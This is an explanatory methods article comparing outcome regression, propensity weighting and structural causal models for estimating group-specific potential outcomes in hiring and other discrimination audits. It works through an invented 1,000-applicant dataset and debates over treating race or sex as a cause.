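# Estimating group-specific potential outcomes in fairness audits: outcome regression, propensity weighting and structural causal models compared

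## What a discrimination audit estimates and what it assumes

A discrimination audit is a study of whether a decision process, such as hiring or lending, disadvantages people because of a protected attribute, meaning the characteristic, such as sex or race, suspected as the basis for discrimination. Most auditors compare how often each group gets the favourable decision. Some also want to know what the average outcome would have been if the same people had belonged to another group, or if the decision-maker had believed they did.

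That average isn't in the records, so auditors have to estimate it. Three procedures can do this from the same table of applicants. Outcome regression models the outcome using each person's group and other recorded characteristics (the covariates), then sets everyone's group to the same value and averages the model's predictions. Propensity weighting averages the observed outcomes, giving more weight to people whose group is rare among those with the same covariates. A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes and on noise. The auditor changes the group and solves the equations again. Before choosing a procedure, the auditor has to define the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, and decide whether it can be determined from the records.

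### Comparing selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an ordinary audit of automated hiring tools. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the minimum the audit must include. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group to get its impact ratio. The auditor may pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. The law requires no particular action on the result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

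Federal practice adds a threshold. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, set out the standard of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. Adverse impact exists when the impact ratio is below 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", and the gap is also too large to put down to chance. The test for chance is

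z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ],

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. The EEOC is now close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but auditors can go on using the arithmetic whatever its official standing.

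Bommasani and colleagues applied this standard to pymetrics, a company that uses online games to screen job applicants. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, a model scores applicants on their play, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5 to the employer. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore about 0.90, well above the threshold.

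The results change when each position is tested separately. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the 772 positions with enough data to test, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. Adverse impact is probably more widespread than these figures show, because more than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

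Pooling hid these disparities because a group can do badly in one job and well in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives the imagined case of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. The two patterns cancel when they are averaged. Pooling can also produce a gap that is absent from the separate decisions. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) recounts that the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants in 1973, although men and women were admitted at about equal rates within departments.

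Splitting the data by position is a clear improvement and matches US guidelines, which treat discrimination job by job. It still doesn't show what would have happened to the same applicants if they had belonged to another group. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more Black applications and 29,320 more Asian ones would have earned a recommendation if the positions with adverse impact had recommended each group at the top group's rate. That calculation equalises rates between groups of different people, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicant quality. They state that adverse impact can justify an investigation without proving illegality. Stanford HAI writes that the tools "increase racial bias", but these rates can't support that causal claim because the study has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

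### One thousand invented applicants

A small invented dataset illustrates the difference between the two questions, with numbers chosen so that a reader can check every step by hand. An employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. Besides this, the employer knows only whether each applicant's experience is high or low.

| Experience | Men | Men hired | Women | Women hired |
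|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 240 (0.60) | 100 | 40 (0.40) |
| Low | 200 | 60 (0.30) | 300 | 60 (0.20) |
| All | 600 | 300 (0.50) | 400 | 100 (0.25) |

The raw hiring rates are 0.50 for men and 0.25 for women, a gap of 25 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. The employer hired 400 of the 1,000, so the overall hiring rate is p = 0.40 and z is about 7.9. An ordinary audit would find adverse impact.

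But two thirds of the men have high experience and only a quarter of the women do, and the employer favours experience in both sexes. Part of the 25 points may come from that difference and part from how the employer treats men and women with the same experience, and the raw gap doesn't separate the two.

### Potential outcomes

The standard notation for the causal question uses potential outcomes. A is the protected attribute and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who gets the job and Y = 0 for one who does not. The potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if A took the value a, so each applicant in the invented data has two, Y(man) and Y(woman). If a rejected woman's sex made the difference, meaning she would have got the job as a man, then her potential outcomes are Y(woman) = 0 and Y(man) = 1.

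The employer's files contain only the first of those two numbers. Hernán and Robins (2020) treat this as a missing data problem in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook. We observe each person's outcome only under the treatment value they actually had, so in general nobody can calculate an effect for a single individual. Rerunning the software recovers some missing outcomes, but not the ones under a different race. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and learned the outcome each would have received for positions they never applied to. They could change the position because each model is a separate piece of code. Race is not among the models' inputs, so they had no way to change it, and nobody knows how a given person would have played the games had they belonged to another group.

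Two kinds of average are more realistic targets. The population mean E[Y(a)] is the average of Y(a) over everyone. For example, E[Y(man)] is the hiring rate if all 1,000 applicants had been men. The within-group mean E[Y(a) | A = a′] is the average of Y(a) over the people in group a′. So E[Y(man) | A = woman] is the rate at which the 400 women would have been hired if they had been men, which is close to what a woman who complains of discrimination wants to know.

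The two kinds can give different answers even with perfect information. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a table of 24 job applicants, 12 women and 12 men, and fill in both potential outcomes for each. Five women and five men get jobs, so the raw gap is zero. If all 24 were women, 12 would get jobs, compared with 9 if all were men, so being a woman raises the hiring rate by 1/8 over the whole population. The effect has a different correct value for each of two other estimands: 1/12 among the actual women (5 jobs as women against 4 as men) and 1/6 among the actual men (7 against 5).

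In a real audit the missing column stays missing, and a short calculation on the invented data shows how much depends on it. Men make up 60% of the applicants and women 40%, so

E[Y(man)] = 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × E[Y(man) | A = woman].

The last term could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, which puts E[Y(man)] between 0.30 and 0.70. The same reasoning puts E[Y(woman)] between 0.10 and 0.70. The difference could therefore range from 40 points in favour of women to 60 points in favour of men. Without further assumptions, we cannot determine even the direction of the effect from the records.

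### Four causal assumptions

Consistency is the assumption that a person's recorded outcome equals their potential outcome for the group they actually belong to: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). It fails when the change the auditor has in mind differs from the one in the records. Suppose an auditor defines Y(man) as the decision on an application with a man's name at the top, but the men in the files also came to an interview. Their recorded outcomes then reflect a name, a voice and a face together, so they are not observations of Y(man) as defined. Employers respond to signals of group membership, and these signals vary. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore seem too hasty in considering the requirement of a single version of the treatment "typically satisfied" in fairness problems because sex and race are intrinsic to a person. Hernán and Robins more usefully suggest, in an example about obesity and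 job interviews, that the relevant treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it, and that the biology behind it may not matter. Some statisticians doubt that an attribute such as sex can be a cause, and defining the treatment as perception partly answers them.

A second assumption, no interference, is that one applicant's outcome does not depend on the group membership of the others. This is plausible for the pymetrics recommendations, because whether an applicant's score passes 0.5 does not depend on who else applied. It is much less plausible for job offers. If the invented employer had 400 vacancies, it would have hired 400 people from an all-male pool and 400 from an all-female pool. Both population means would be 0.40 and their difference zero, however strongly the employer preferred men. When the number of places is fixed, "the outcome if she had been a man" is well defined only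 once the auditor states what happens to everyone else. The usual choice is to change one applicant and leave the rest as they are.

Most of the argument over any particular audit will concern unconfoundedness, the assumption that group membership is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same covariates. (Hernán and Robins call it exchangeability, Makhlouf and colleagues ignorability.) In the invented data, this assumption lets the auditor use the 0.60 hiring rate of highly experienced men as an estimate of the rate that highly experienced women would have had as men. Suppose the employer also values a professional licence, which more of the men hold and which the dataset omits. The licences raise the men's hiring rate, so 0.60 overstates the rate the women would have had as men.

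The table would look the same if this were so. To test the assumption, an auditor would have to compare the men's outcomes with the women's Y(man), which cannot be observed. The table constructed by Makhlouf and colleagues contains both potential outcomes, so the assumption can be checked there. In its flexible-schedule jobs, 2 of the 8 women got the job, whereas 2 of the 4 men would have got it as women. Unconfoundedness given job type therefore fails, but an auditor with only the observed columns could not have known. Collecting more covariates makes the assumption more believable, and an auditor can calculate how strong an omitted cause would have to be to overturn a result, but neither step tests the assumption.

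Overlap, which Hernán and Robins call positivity, is the assumption that every combination of covariates that occurs has some chance of occurring in each group. If an auditor records which college each applicant attended, a single applicant from a women's college violates this assumption, because the college has no male graduates for comparison. Unlike violations of unconfoundedness, violations of overlap can be seen in the data, and an auditor can look for them by checking for empty cells. The invented data have no empty cells; the smallest holds 100 people.

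How much overlap an audit needs depends on the estimand. If none of the 400 women had high experience, the auditor could not estimate E[Y(woman)] for the whole population, because there would be no data on how the employer treats highly experienced women. The auditor could still estimate the within-group mean E[Y(man) | A = woman], which requires only men who resemble the women in the data. Overlap is also needed only on the covariates required for unconfoundedness. If the employer ignores college, and college is unrelated to anything else that affects hiring, the auditor can leave it out. But adding covariates to make the groups comparable, as unconfoundedness requires, makes overlap harder to achieve because each covariate divides the applicants into smaller cells.

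### Correct specification

The four assumptions concern the world and how it produced the records. If they hold, unlimited records of the same kind would be enough to calculate the missing averages. Estimating those averages from a finite file is a separate task. Hernán and Robins treat the two separately in their book, covering causal inference without models in the first part and with models in the second.

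The auditor only needs to count when there is one two-valued covariate, as in the table above. But 20 such covariates produce 1,048,576 combinations, or more than two million cells when men and women are counted separately. The 3.4 million applicants in the pymetrics data would average fewer than two per cell. The auditor therefore has to fit a model that uses data from similar cells to estimate values for the sparse ones. This adds the requirement of correct specification, which means that the model's form must be able to represent the true relationship.

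The invented data show how a reasonable-looking form can fail. If the hiring rates in the table are the true ones, a model in which being a woman lowers the hiring rate by the same number of percentage points at every level of experience cannot reproduce them, because the gap is 20 points at high experience and 10 at low. A model in which women's rate is a fixed fraction of men's fits exactly, since the fraction is two thirds at both levels. The model of group membership in propensity weighting can also have the wrong form, as can each equation of a structural causal model. Auditors can test a model's form against the data, at least where the data are plentiful. But a good fit is not evidence of unconfoundedness, because an auditor whose model reproduces every hiring rate in the table would still attribute to sex whatever the unrecorded licence contributed.

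## Deciding which group attribute is changed, and when

To define Y(man) for a woman in the invented data, an auditor has to say what would be different about her. The change could be that the employer takes her for a man from her application, with the rest of her CV unaltered. It could also be that she was male from birth, in which case she might well have applied with a different CV, since sex affects what people study, which jobs they get and how long they stay in them.

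The role of experience depends on which change the auditor is considering. If only the employer's perception of the applicant's sex changes, experience is already fixed, and the auditor can compare men and women with equal experience. If sex changes from birth, experience is a mediator, a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. The effect of sex through every route is its total effect, and the part that bypasses the mediators is a direct effect. Comparing applicants with equal experience leaves out the effect that passes through experience, so it can't give the total effect.

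### Perceived characteristics

US law typically forbids action taken "because of" a trait. This wording suggests a causal inquiry, as Greiner (2007) pointed out in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*. But many statisticians were reluctant to call race or sex a cause. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause has to be something an experimenter could at least in principle assign, and nobody can assign a person's race.

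Greiner and Rubin (2011) later proposed a way round the problem in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. They defined the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the trait, which an experimenter can manipulate, rather than the trait itself. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known hiring experiment in which researchers randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on CVs and sent them to employers. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. An auditor who has only records can ask what such an experiment would have found.

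Defining the treatment as perception of the trait also determines when it occurs. In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, but adds that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for what happened earlier. We don't usually blame an employer for discrimination in schools, so a hiring audit can take educational achievement as given. A university that spends less on women's sport because its female students show less interest is a harder case. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and we may want the university to counteract that stereotyping. An auditor who takes that view can't adjust for interest, even though it came before the spending decision. This leaves fewer covariates, which makes unconfoundedness harder to believe.

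Which covariates to adjust for therefore depends partly on when each was determined and partly on who is responsible for it. For the invented employer, the natural moment for the change is when a recruiter first reads the name on the application. Experience and qualifications come before that moment. An interview score comes after it and may reflect an interviewer's bias, so adjusting for the score could hide some of the discrimination. Greiner's difficulty arises again with internal applicants. If the employer has promoted men faster for years, their greater experience is partly the employer's doing, and adjusting for experience would excuse that.

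### Decisions made in stages

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) works through the timing for criminal charges. A police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor then reads the officer's report and decides whether to bring charges. Each forms a perception of the person's race. The arrest comes after the officer's perception but before the prosecutor's, so a researcher studying prosecutors can treat the arrest, the report and the criminal record as already fixed.

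Writing M = 1 for people whom officers arrested, the researchers define their estimand as

E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1].

Here Y(b, 1) is the charging decision on an arrested person whom the prosecutor perceives as Black, and Y(w, 1) is the decision if the prosecutor perceives the same person as white. The second-stage sample average treatment effect is the average difference between the two among arrested people. Estimating it requires overlap and "subset ignorability", or unconfoundedness among the arrested. The researcher compares charging rates by race within each combination of covariates, then weights each difference by the share of arrested people with that combination. The estimate can be right even if officers discriminated in making arrests, as long as the researcher has adjusted for everything else that influenced the prosecutor.

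Changing both perceptions gives a different quantity, which Gaebler and colleagues call the total effect:

E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))].

Suppose officers have stopped 100 people. The officers would arrest 60 if they perceived everyone as Black and 40 if they perceived everyone as white. Prosecutors charge half of those arrested, regardless of race. The second-stage effect is zero because no prosecutor discriminates. The total effect is 10 percentage points because 30 of the 100 would face charges if perceived as Black and 20 if perceived as white.

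No starting point is inherently the right one. The 10 points are the total effect if the process starts with the arrest decision. If it starts earlier, when the officer spots someone and decides whether to stop them, the same 10 points are a second-stage effect among the people stopped. The researchers point out that even birth is not an ultimate starting point for race, because one could go back to the race of the parents. They also warn that later stages are hard to isolate when one person makes every decision, as when an officer both stops someone and uses force. A similar problem arises when a recruiter both reads the CVs and conducts the interviews.

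Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large US county and concluded that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging. This finding covers only prosecutors' decisions. If officers write harsher reports about Black suspects and prosecutors believe them, the second-stage effect can still be zero. The researchers state that they are not trying to measure this earlier discrimination. This scope suits an audit of one office, but a defendant could reasonably find it too narrow.

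### Whether race or sex can change alone

The practical form of Holland's objection is fairly weak. Mossé and colleagues note that researchers can't make people smoke either, but still estimate the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and the philosopher Lily Hu have a deeper objection. They doubt that race or sex is the kind of thing that could change while everything else stayed the same.

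In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the model in which discrimination is the "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. She argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, and that the charge requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race and a moral theory of how people should be treated given those practices.

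Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, challenge modularity, the formal assumption in structural causal models that a researcher can alter one causal link and leave the others unchanged. In the usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions data, sex influences an applicant's choice of department, and both influence admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. The arrow from sex to department presupposes instead that sex exists apart from such associations and then causes a preference for some subjects.

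They explain this with the example of religion. Beliefs such as the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so they are not effects of being Catholic. Some Catholics never go to Mass, but it is unclear what the effect of Catholicism apart from all its beliefs and practices would mean.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that defining the treatment as perceived race does not remove the difficulty. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. Someone who perceives race, they argue, interprets the rest of the situation through it. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects the Black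 suspect to be there but not the white one, so matching the files on location makes them differ in how surprising that location is.

The same goes for the number of previous arrests, which researchers routinely hold fixed. If police arrest Black people more readily, a clean record is more remarkable for a Black suspect than for a white one. A researcher who compares people with equal records has therefore assumed that prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to researchers presenting such assumptions as statistical adjustments, not to the assumptions themselves. They also reject Gaebler and colleagues' separation of the prosecutor's discrimination from everything that came before, because past discrimination has shaped what prosecutors perceive when they perceive race.

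This is a strong argument against the idea that "all else equal" has a neutral meaning, but a weaker objection to the experiment with names on CVs. Recruiters draw inferences from a name after reading it, so the measured effect includes those inferences. The experiment still shows how recruiters respond to the name on that CV, but whether the right lines were held fixed remains an open question.

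### Choosing what to hold fixed

One reply is to treat race as a collection of components, as Wasow and Sen (2025) do in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. A researcher can then vary one component, such as skin colour or a name, and study its effect, but the result applies to that component rather than to race as a whole.

Mossé and colleagues still treat race as a cause, but describe it at a different level from its components. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was red or because it was crimson. Colour can have effects even though nobody can change it from red to blue without changing the shade. Similarly, race can be a summary of traits such as ancestry, appearance and education, and modularity has to hold only within each level. This works neatly if every way of changing the components has about the same effect on the outcome.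 Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV and "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, both alter the race a reader is likely to infer, but they may well have different effects.

The reply also doesn't settle which traits should change along with the attribute. Mossé and colleagues imagine an audit in which a man and a woman with matching CVs attend interviews, both wearing make-up and skirts. The auditors could claim to have held everything but gender fixed. A critic would answer that expectations about clothing are part of gender, so the clothes should have changed too. Mossé and colleagues accept that this is a moral question as well as a factual one.

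The most direct reply is Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, which denies that a causal effect has to hold all else equal. Let ȳ(z, v) be the average response to a person of race z with other traits v. The all-else-equal effect applies one set of weights ρ(v) to both races:

Σᵥ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v).

The within-race effect gives each race its own typical traits, with weights q₁(v) and q₀(v):

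Σᵥ ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σᵥ ȳ(0, v) q₀(v).

Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing an experiment on Hispanic voters. They heard a campaign speech by a candidate presented either as Josh Martin, who is White, or as Josué Martínez, who is Latino. In two versions the speech included some Spanish, with either an American or a native accent. On a scale from 0 to 1, voters gave both candidates 0.49 when the accent was American. With a native accent, the Anglo candidate scored 0.63 and the Hispanic candidate 0.62. Among real candidates for the US House who advertised in Spanish, 96 percent of Anglos had an American accent and 83 percent of Hispanics a native one. With those shares as weights, the within-race effect is

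(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10.

The all-else-equal effect is −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do favour Hispanic candidates, provided we count native Spanish as part of being Hispanic. But all of the 0.10 comes from the accent, and voters rewarded the Anglo candidate for it just as much. A sceptic could reasonably call this a preference for native speakers. The invented hiring data pose the same problem. Assigning men and women the experience typical of their own group just reproduces the raw 25-point gap, and the employer will answer that experience is a legitimate reason to hire someone.

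Between the two extremes, an auditor can hold some traits fixed and let others vary. Leavitt gives a precedent from health care, where the Institute of Medicine counts a racial difference in treatment as a disparity unless needs, preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment explain it. Researchers applying that definition hold health status fixed and let income differ by race as it does in reality. A hiring auditor could similarly hold experience fixed and let career breaks vary.

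Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think every stage of a study of discrimination depends on moral assumptions. Leavitt confines those assumptions to the choice of estimand and treats estimating it as a statistical problem. Leavitt's division is more useful to an auditor because it shows which part needs a moral defence and which needs statistical checks. However, it relies on experiments that randomise both race and the other traits, and Leavitt leaves extending it to ordinary records for later work. With records, estimating a within-race effect would also require that the hiring rates at each level of experience reflect experience itself, not something else experienced applicants share.

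### Audits in which the decision is the treatment

Some audits hold the protected attribute fixed and estimate what would happen under a different decision. A lender might ask what share of women and what share of men would repay if everyone received a loan. The estimands are E[Y(loan) | A = woman] and E[Y(loan) | A = man], where Y is now repayment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Amanda Coston and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, comparing groups on the outcomes that would follow a given decision, with child welfare as one application.

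The manipulability dispute does not arise here, because a lender can grant or refuse a loan. Unconfoundedness and overlap must hold for the lender's decision instead of the protected attribute. The same approach applies to a judge's decision to detain or release a defendant, with reoffending as the outcome.

An audit of repayment can disagree with an audit of approval. Suppose 80 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women would repay, but the lender approves 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. An audit of repayment finds no difference between the groups. Equal repayment rates make the gap in approvals harder to justify, but they don't establish that the lender would have approved a rejected woman if it had believed she was a man. To test that, the auditor has to treat approval as the outcome and perceived sex as the treatment.

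### Self-reported, recorded and inferred labels

The group column in a dataset may not measure the attribute the auditor wants to study. Gaebler and colleagues distinguish the race a person identifies with from the race the officer perceives and the race the prosecutor perceives. Self-reported race suits a question about membership from birth. In an audit of perception it is only a proxy, especially if applicants reported it on a form the recruiter never saw. A label the decision-maker recorded is closer to perception, but the date it was recorded also matters, since someone may have entered it after the decision.

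Respondents' perception of a candidate's group can differ from the label. In Leavitt's reanalysis, when the candidate presented as White spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35 percent of respondents perceived him as Hispanic, compared with 8 percent when he spoke only English.

Auditors without group labels often infer them from names or addresses. These methods give each person a probability of belonging to each group, and analysts commonly round it to the likeliest group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) analyses the effect of this rounding. In an invented example, an employer hires 50 percent of men and 25 percent of women. One batch of applicants has names that belong to women 60 percent of the time, and another has names that belong to women 10 percent of the time. The batches' hiring rates are 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.35 and 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.475.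 An analyst who labels the first batch "women" and the second "men" finds a gap of 12.5 percentage points, half the true gap. Dividing 12.5 by the difference in probabilities, 0.5, gives the true gap of 25 points.

Rounding the probabilities to labels also makes confidence intervals less reliable. In Kurbucz's main simulation, intervals based on rounded labels were 39 percent narrower than the correct ones and contained the true value only 1 percent of the time. Using the probabilities themselves solves this if they are accurate at every level of the covariates and if the inferred score carries no further information about the outcome once true group and covariates are known. The second condition is doubtful in a hiring audit because recruiters read the names too, and may treat a man as a woman if his name leads them to think he is one. Even when both conditions hold, the result is a difference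 between groups, and interpreting it as an effect requires the usual causal assumptions.

### The written statement

Before estimating anything, the auditor should write down the attribute, the moment at which it changes, the population, the outcome, and which covariates come before and after that moment. The statement should also say where the group labels came from and give a reason for each trait held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers seem to sort traits after the fact according to which effects they consider wrongful, and a dated statement is a good protection against that. For the invented employer, it could take either of these forms:

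| | Perceived sex | Sex from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Sex as the recruiter perceives it | Sex as a lifelong characteristic |
| Moment | When the recruiter first reads the name | Birth |
| Population | The 1,000 applicants, changed one at a time | The same 1,000 people |
| Outcome | A job offer on this application | A job offer from this employer |
| Before | Experience and everything else on the CV | Parents' circumstances, place of birth |
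| After | Interview scores, recruiter's notes | Education, experience, the decision to apply |

The employer's file could be enough to estimate the perceived version if the recruiter relied on little besides experience. The birth version is much harder to estimate because sex affects whether someone applies, and the file includes only people who applied.

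## Outcome regression, step by step

An auditor estimates the effect of perceived sex by comparing men and women with equal experience. Outcome regression makes this comparison with a model of the outcome.

Let μ(a, x) = E[Y | A = a, X = x] be the average outcome among people in group a with covariates x. The population mean is then

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ μ(a, x) P(X = x).

The overall mean E[Y(a)] is the average of Y(a) at each level of the covariates, weighted by the share of people at that level. Unconfoundedness lets us replace each of these averages with the average for members of group a at the same level. Consistency means that those members' potential outcomes Y(a) are their recorded outcomes, and overlap ensures that every level has some members of group a. For the within-group mean E[Y(a) | A = a′], the weights are instead P(X = x | A = a′), the share of group a′ at each level.

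In a finite file, a fitted model μ̂ takes the place of μ, and the estimate is the average prediction for the n people in the file:

(1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(a, Xᵢ).

For a within-group mean, the auditor averages over the members of that group only. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the covariates X, using the written statement of what comes before the change and what comes after.
2. Fit a model that predicts Y from A and X.
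3. Set A to "man" for every applicant, whatever their actual sex, and record the predictions. Then do the same with "woman".
4. Average each set of predictions.
5. Draw a new sample of n people from the file, with replacement, and repeat steps 2 to 4. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the estimates form a confidence interval. This is the bootstrap.

The first step can go wrong if the auditor leaves out a relevant covariate, such as a professional licence, or adjusts for something the decision-maker had no good reason to use. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that researchers pay far less attention to the second problem, known as included-variable bias. For example, if an employer favours members of a mostly male golf club, adjusting for membership would make the employer look fairer than it is.

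### The invented applicants

A saturated model has a separate parameter for every combination of group and covariate values. The invented data have four combinations, so the predictions are simply the four hiring rates: 0.60 and 0.30 for men with high and low experience, and 0.40 and 0.20 for women. Half of the 1,000 applicants have high experience, which gives

E[Y(man)] = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45

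E[Y(woman)] = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30.

The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 25. A quarter of the women have high experience, so applying the men's rates to the women gives an average of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.375. Two thirds of the men have high experience, so applying the women's rates to the men gives an average of 0.333.

| Average over | Treated as men | Treated as women | Difference |
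|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| The 400 women | 0.375 | 0.25 (observed) | 0.125 |
| The 600 men | 0.50 (observed) | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The difference is largest for the men because more of them have high experience, and the employer treats the sexes most differently at that level.

A bootstrap would give the 15-point estimate a standard error of about 3.4 points and an interval of roughly 8 to 22 points. About half of the variance comes from the 100 highly experienced women, because their hiring rate counts for half of E[Y(woman)] although they are only a tenth of the applicants.

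Adjustment can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the raw rates. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a system that fires 5.8 percent of teachers, whether their classes started the year with low or high scores. Low-scoring classes are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the system rarely fires anyone. In rich neighbourhoods, it fires a quarter of the teachers with low-scoring classes. Half the schools are in poor neighbourhoods and half in rich ones, so the formula gives a firing rate of 13 percent if every teacher had a low-scoring class and 4.4 percent if every teacher had a high-scoring one.

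### A separate regression for each group

Many analysts fit one model to the men and another to the women. *The Generalized Oaxaca-Blinder Estimator* (Guo and Basse, 2020) sets out the steps. The analyst uses the men's model to predict the missing Y(man) for each woman, keeps the men's recorded outcomes, and averages Y(man) over everyone. The women's model is used in the same way to predict Y(woman) for the men. In the invented data, the men got 300 jobs and the men's model predicts 0.375 × 400 = 150 for the women, so the average Y(man) is 450 / 1,000, or 0.45 again.

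Filling in only the missing outcomes gives the same estimate as using predictions for everyone if each model's average prediction equals the average actual outcome in the group it was fitted to. *No-harm calibration for generalized Oaxaca-Blinder estimators* (2020) calls this property prediction unbiasedness. Ordinary linear and logistic regressions have it, but many machine-learning models do not.

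The method goes back to work by Peters in 1941 and Belson in 1956, and statisticians often call it Peters–Belson regression. Economists know it as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after two papers from 1973, and usually present it as a way of splitting a gap into two parts. Let x be 1 for high experience and 0 for low. The men's regression line is 0.30 + 0.30x and the women's is 0.20 + 0.20x. The average of x is 2/3 for men and 1/4 for women. Adding and subtracting the value of the men's line at the women's average gives

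0.50 − 0.25 = 0.30 × (2/3 − 1/4) + [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.30 − 0.20) × 1/4] = 0.125 + 0.125.

The first 12.5 points are the "explained" part, which comes from the difference in experience. The second 12.5 are the "unexplained" part, and they equal the women's difference in the table above.

With more covariates, linear regression can predict hiring rates below 0 or above 1, so logistic regression is often better for a yes-or-no outcome. However, logistic regression can fail in small groups. *Model-assisted complier average treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments with non-compliance* (2021) points out that the coefficients may not exist if the covariates perfectly separate the successes from the failures. This would happen if an employer had hired all eight of its highly experienced female applicants and no other women. Separate regressions make this more likely because each uses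 only part of the data.

### The choice of reference group

Using the men's rates as the reference describes what would happen to the women if the employer treated them as men, and using the women's rates describes what would happen to the men if the employer treated them as women. The unexplained part of the 25-point raw gap is 12.5 points (half) for the women and 16.7 points (two thirds) for the men, and each figure is correct for its own group.

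The wording of a study can obscure this choice. *Racial disparities in mortality after severe traumatic brain injury in childhood*, a medical study using the decomposition, examines how much disparity would remain if the disadvantaged group had the advantaged group's covariates. In the invented data, this means giving the women the men's experience while keeping the women's hiring rates. The result is 0.333, which leaves a gap of 16.7 points. The 0.333 is the figure for men treated as women, although the question seems to be about women. Readers can tell which population a decomposition describes by checking whose covariates the analyst averaged over.

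Other references mix the two groups' outcomes. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main proposals all have the form

w Y(man) + (1 − w) Y(woman).

If w is constant, the unexplained part is 1 − w times the men's difference plus w times the women's. In *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials*, Cotton wanted to separate how much discrimination harms the minority from how much it benefits the majority. Cotton's reference sets w to the advantaged group's share, here 0.6, which gives reference hiring rates of 0.52 for high experience and 0.26 for low. Against these rates, the women lose 7.5 points and the men gain 6.7, a total of 14.2. This differs slightly from the 15-point population effect because the population effect gives the 0.6 weight to the men's difference, while Cotton's reference gives it to the women's.

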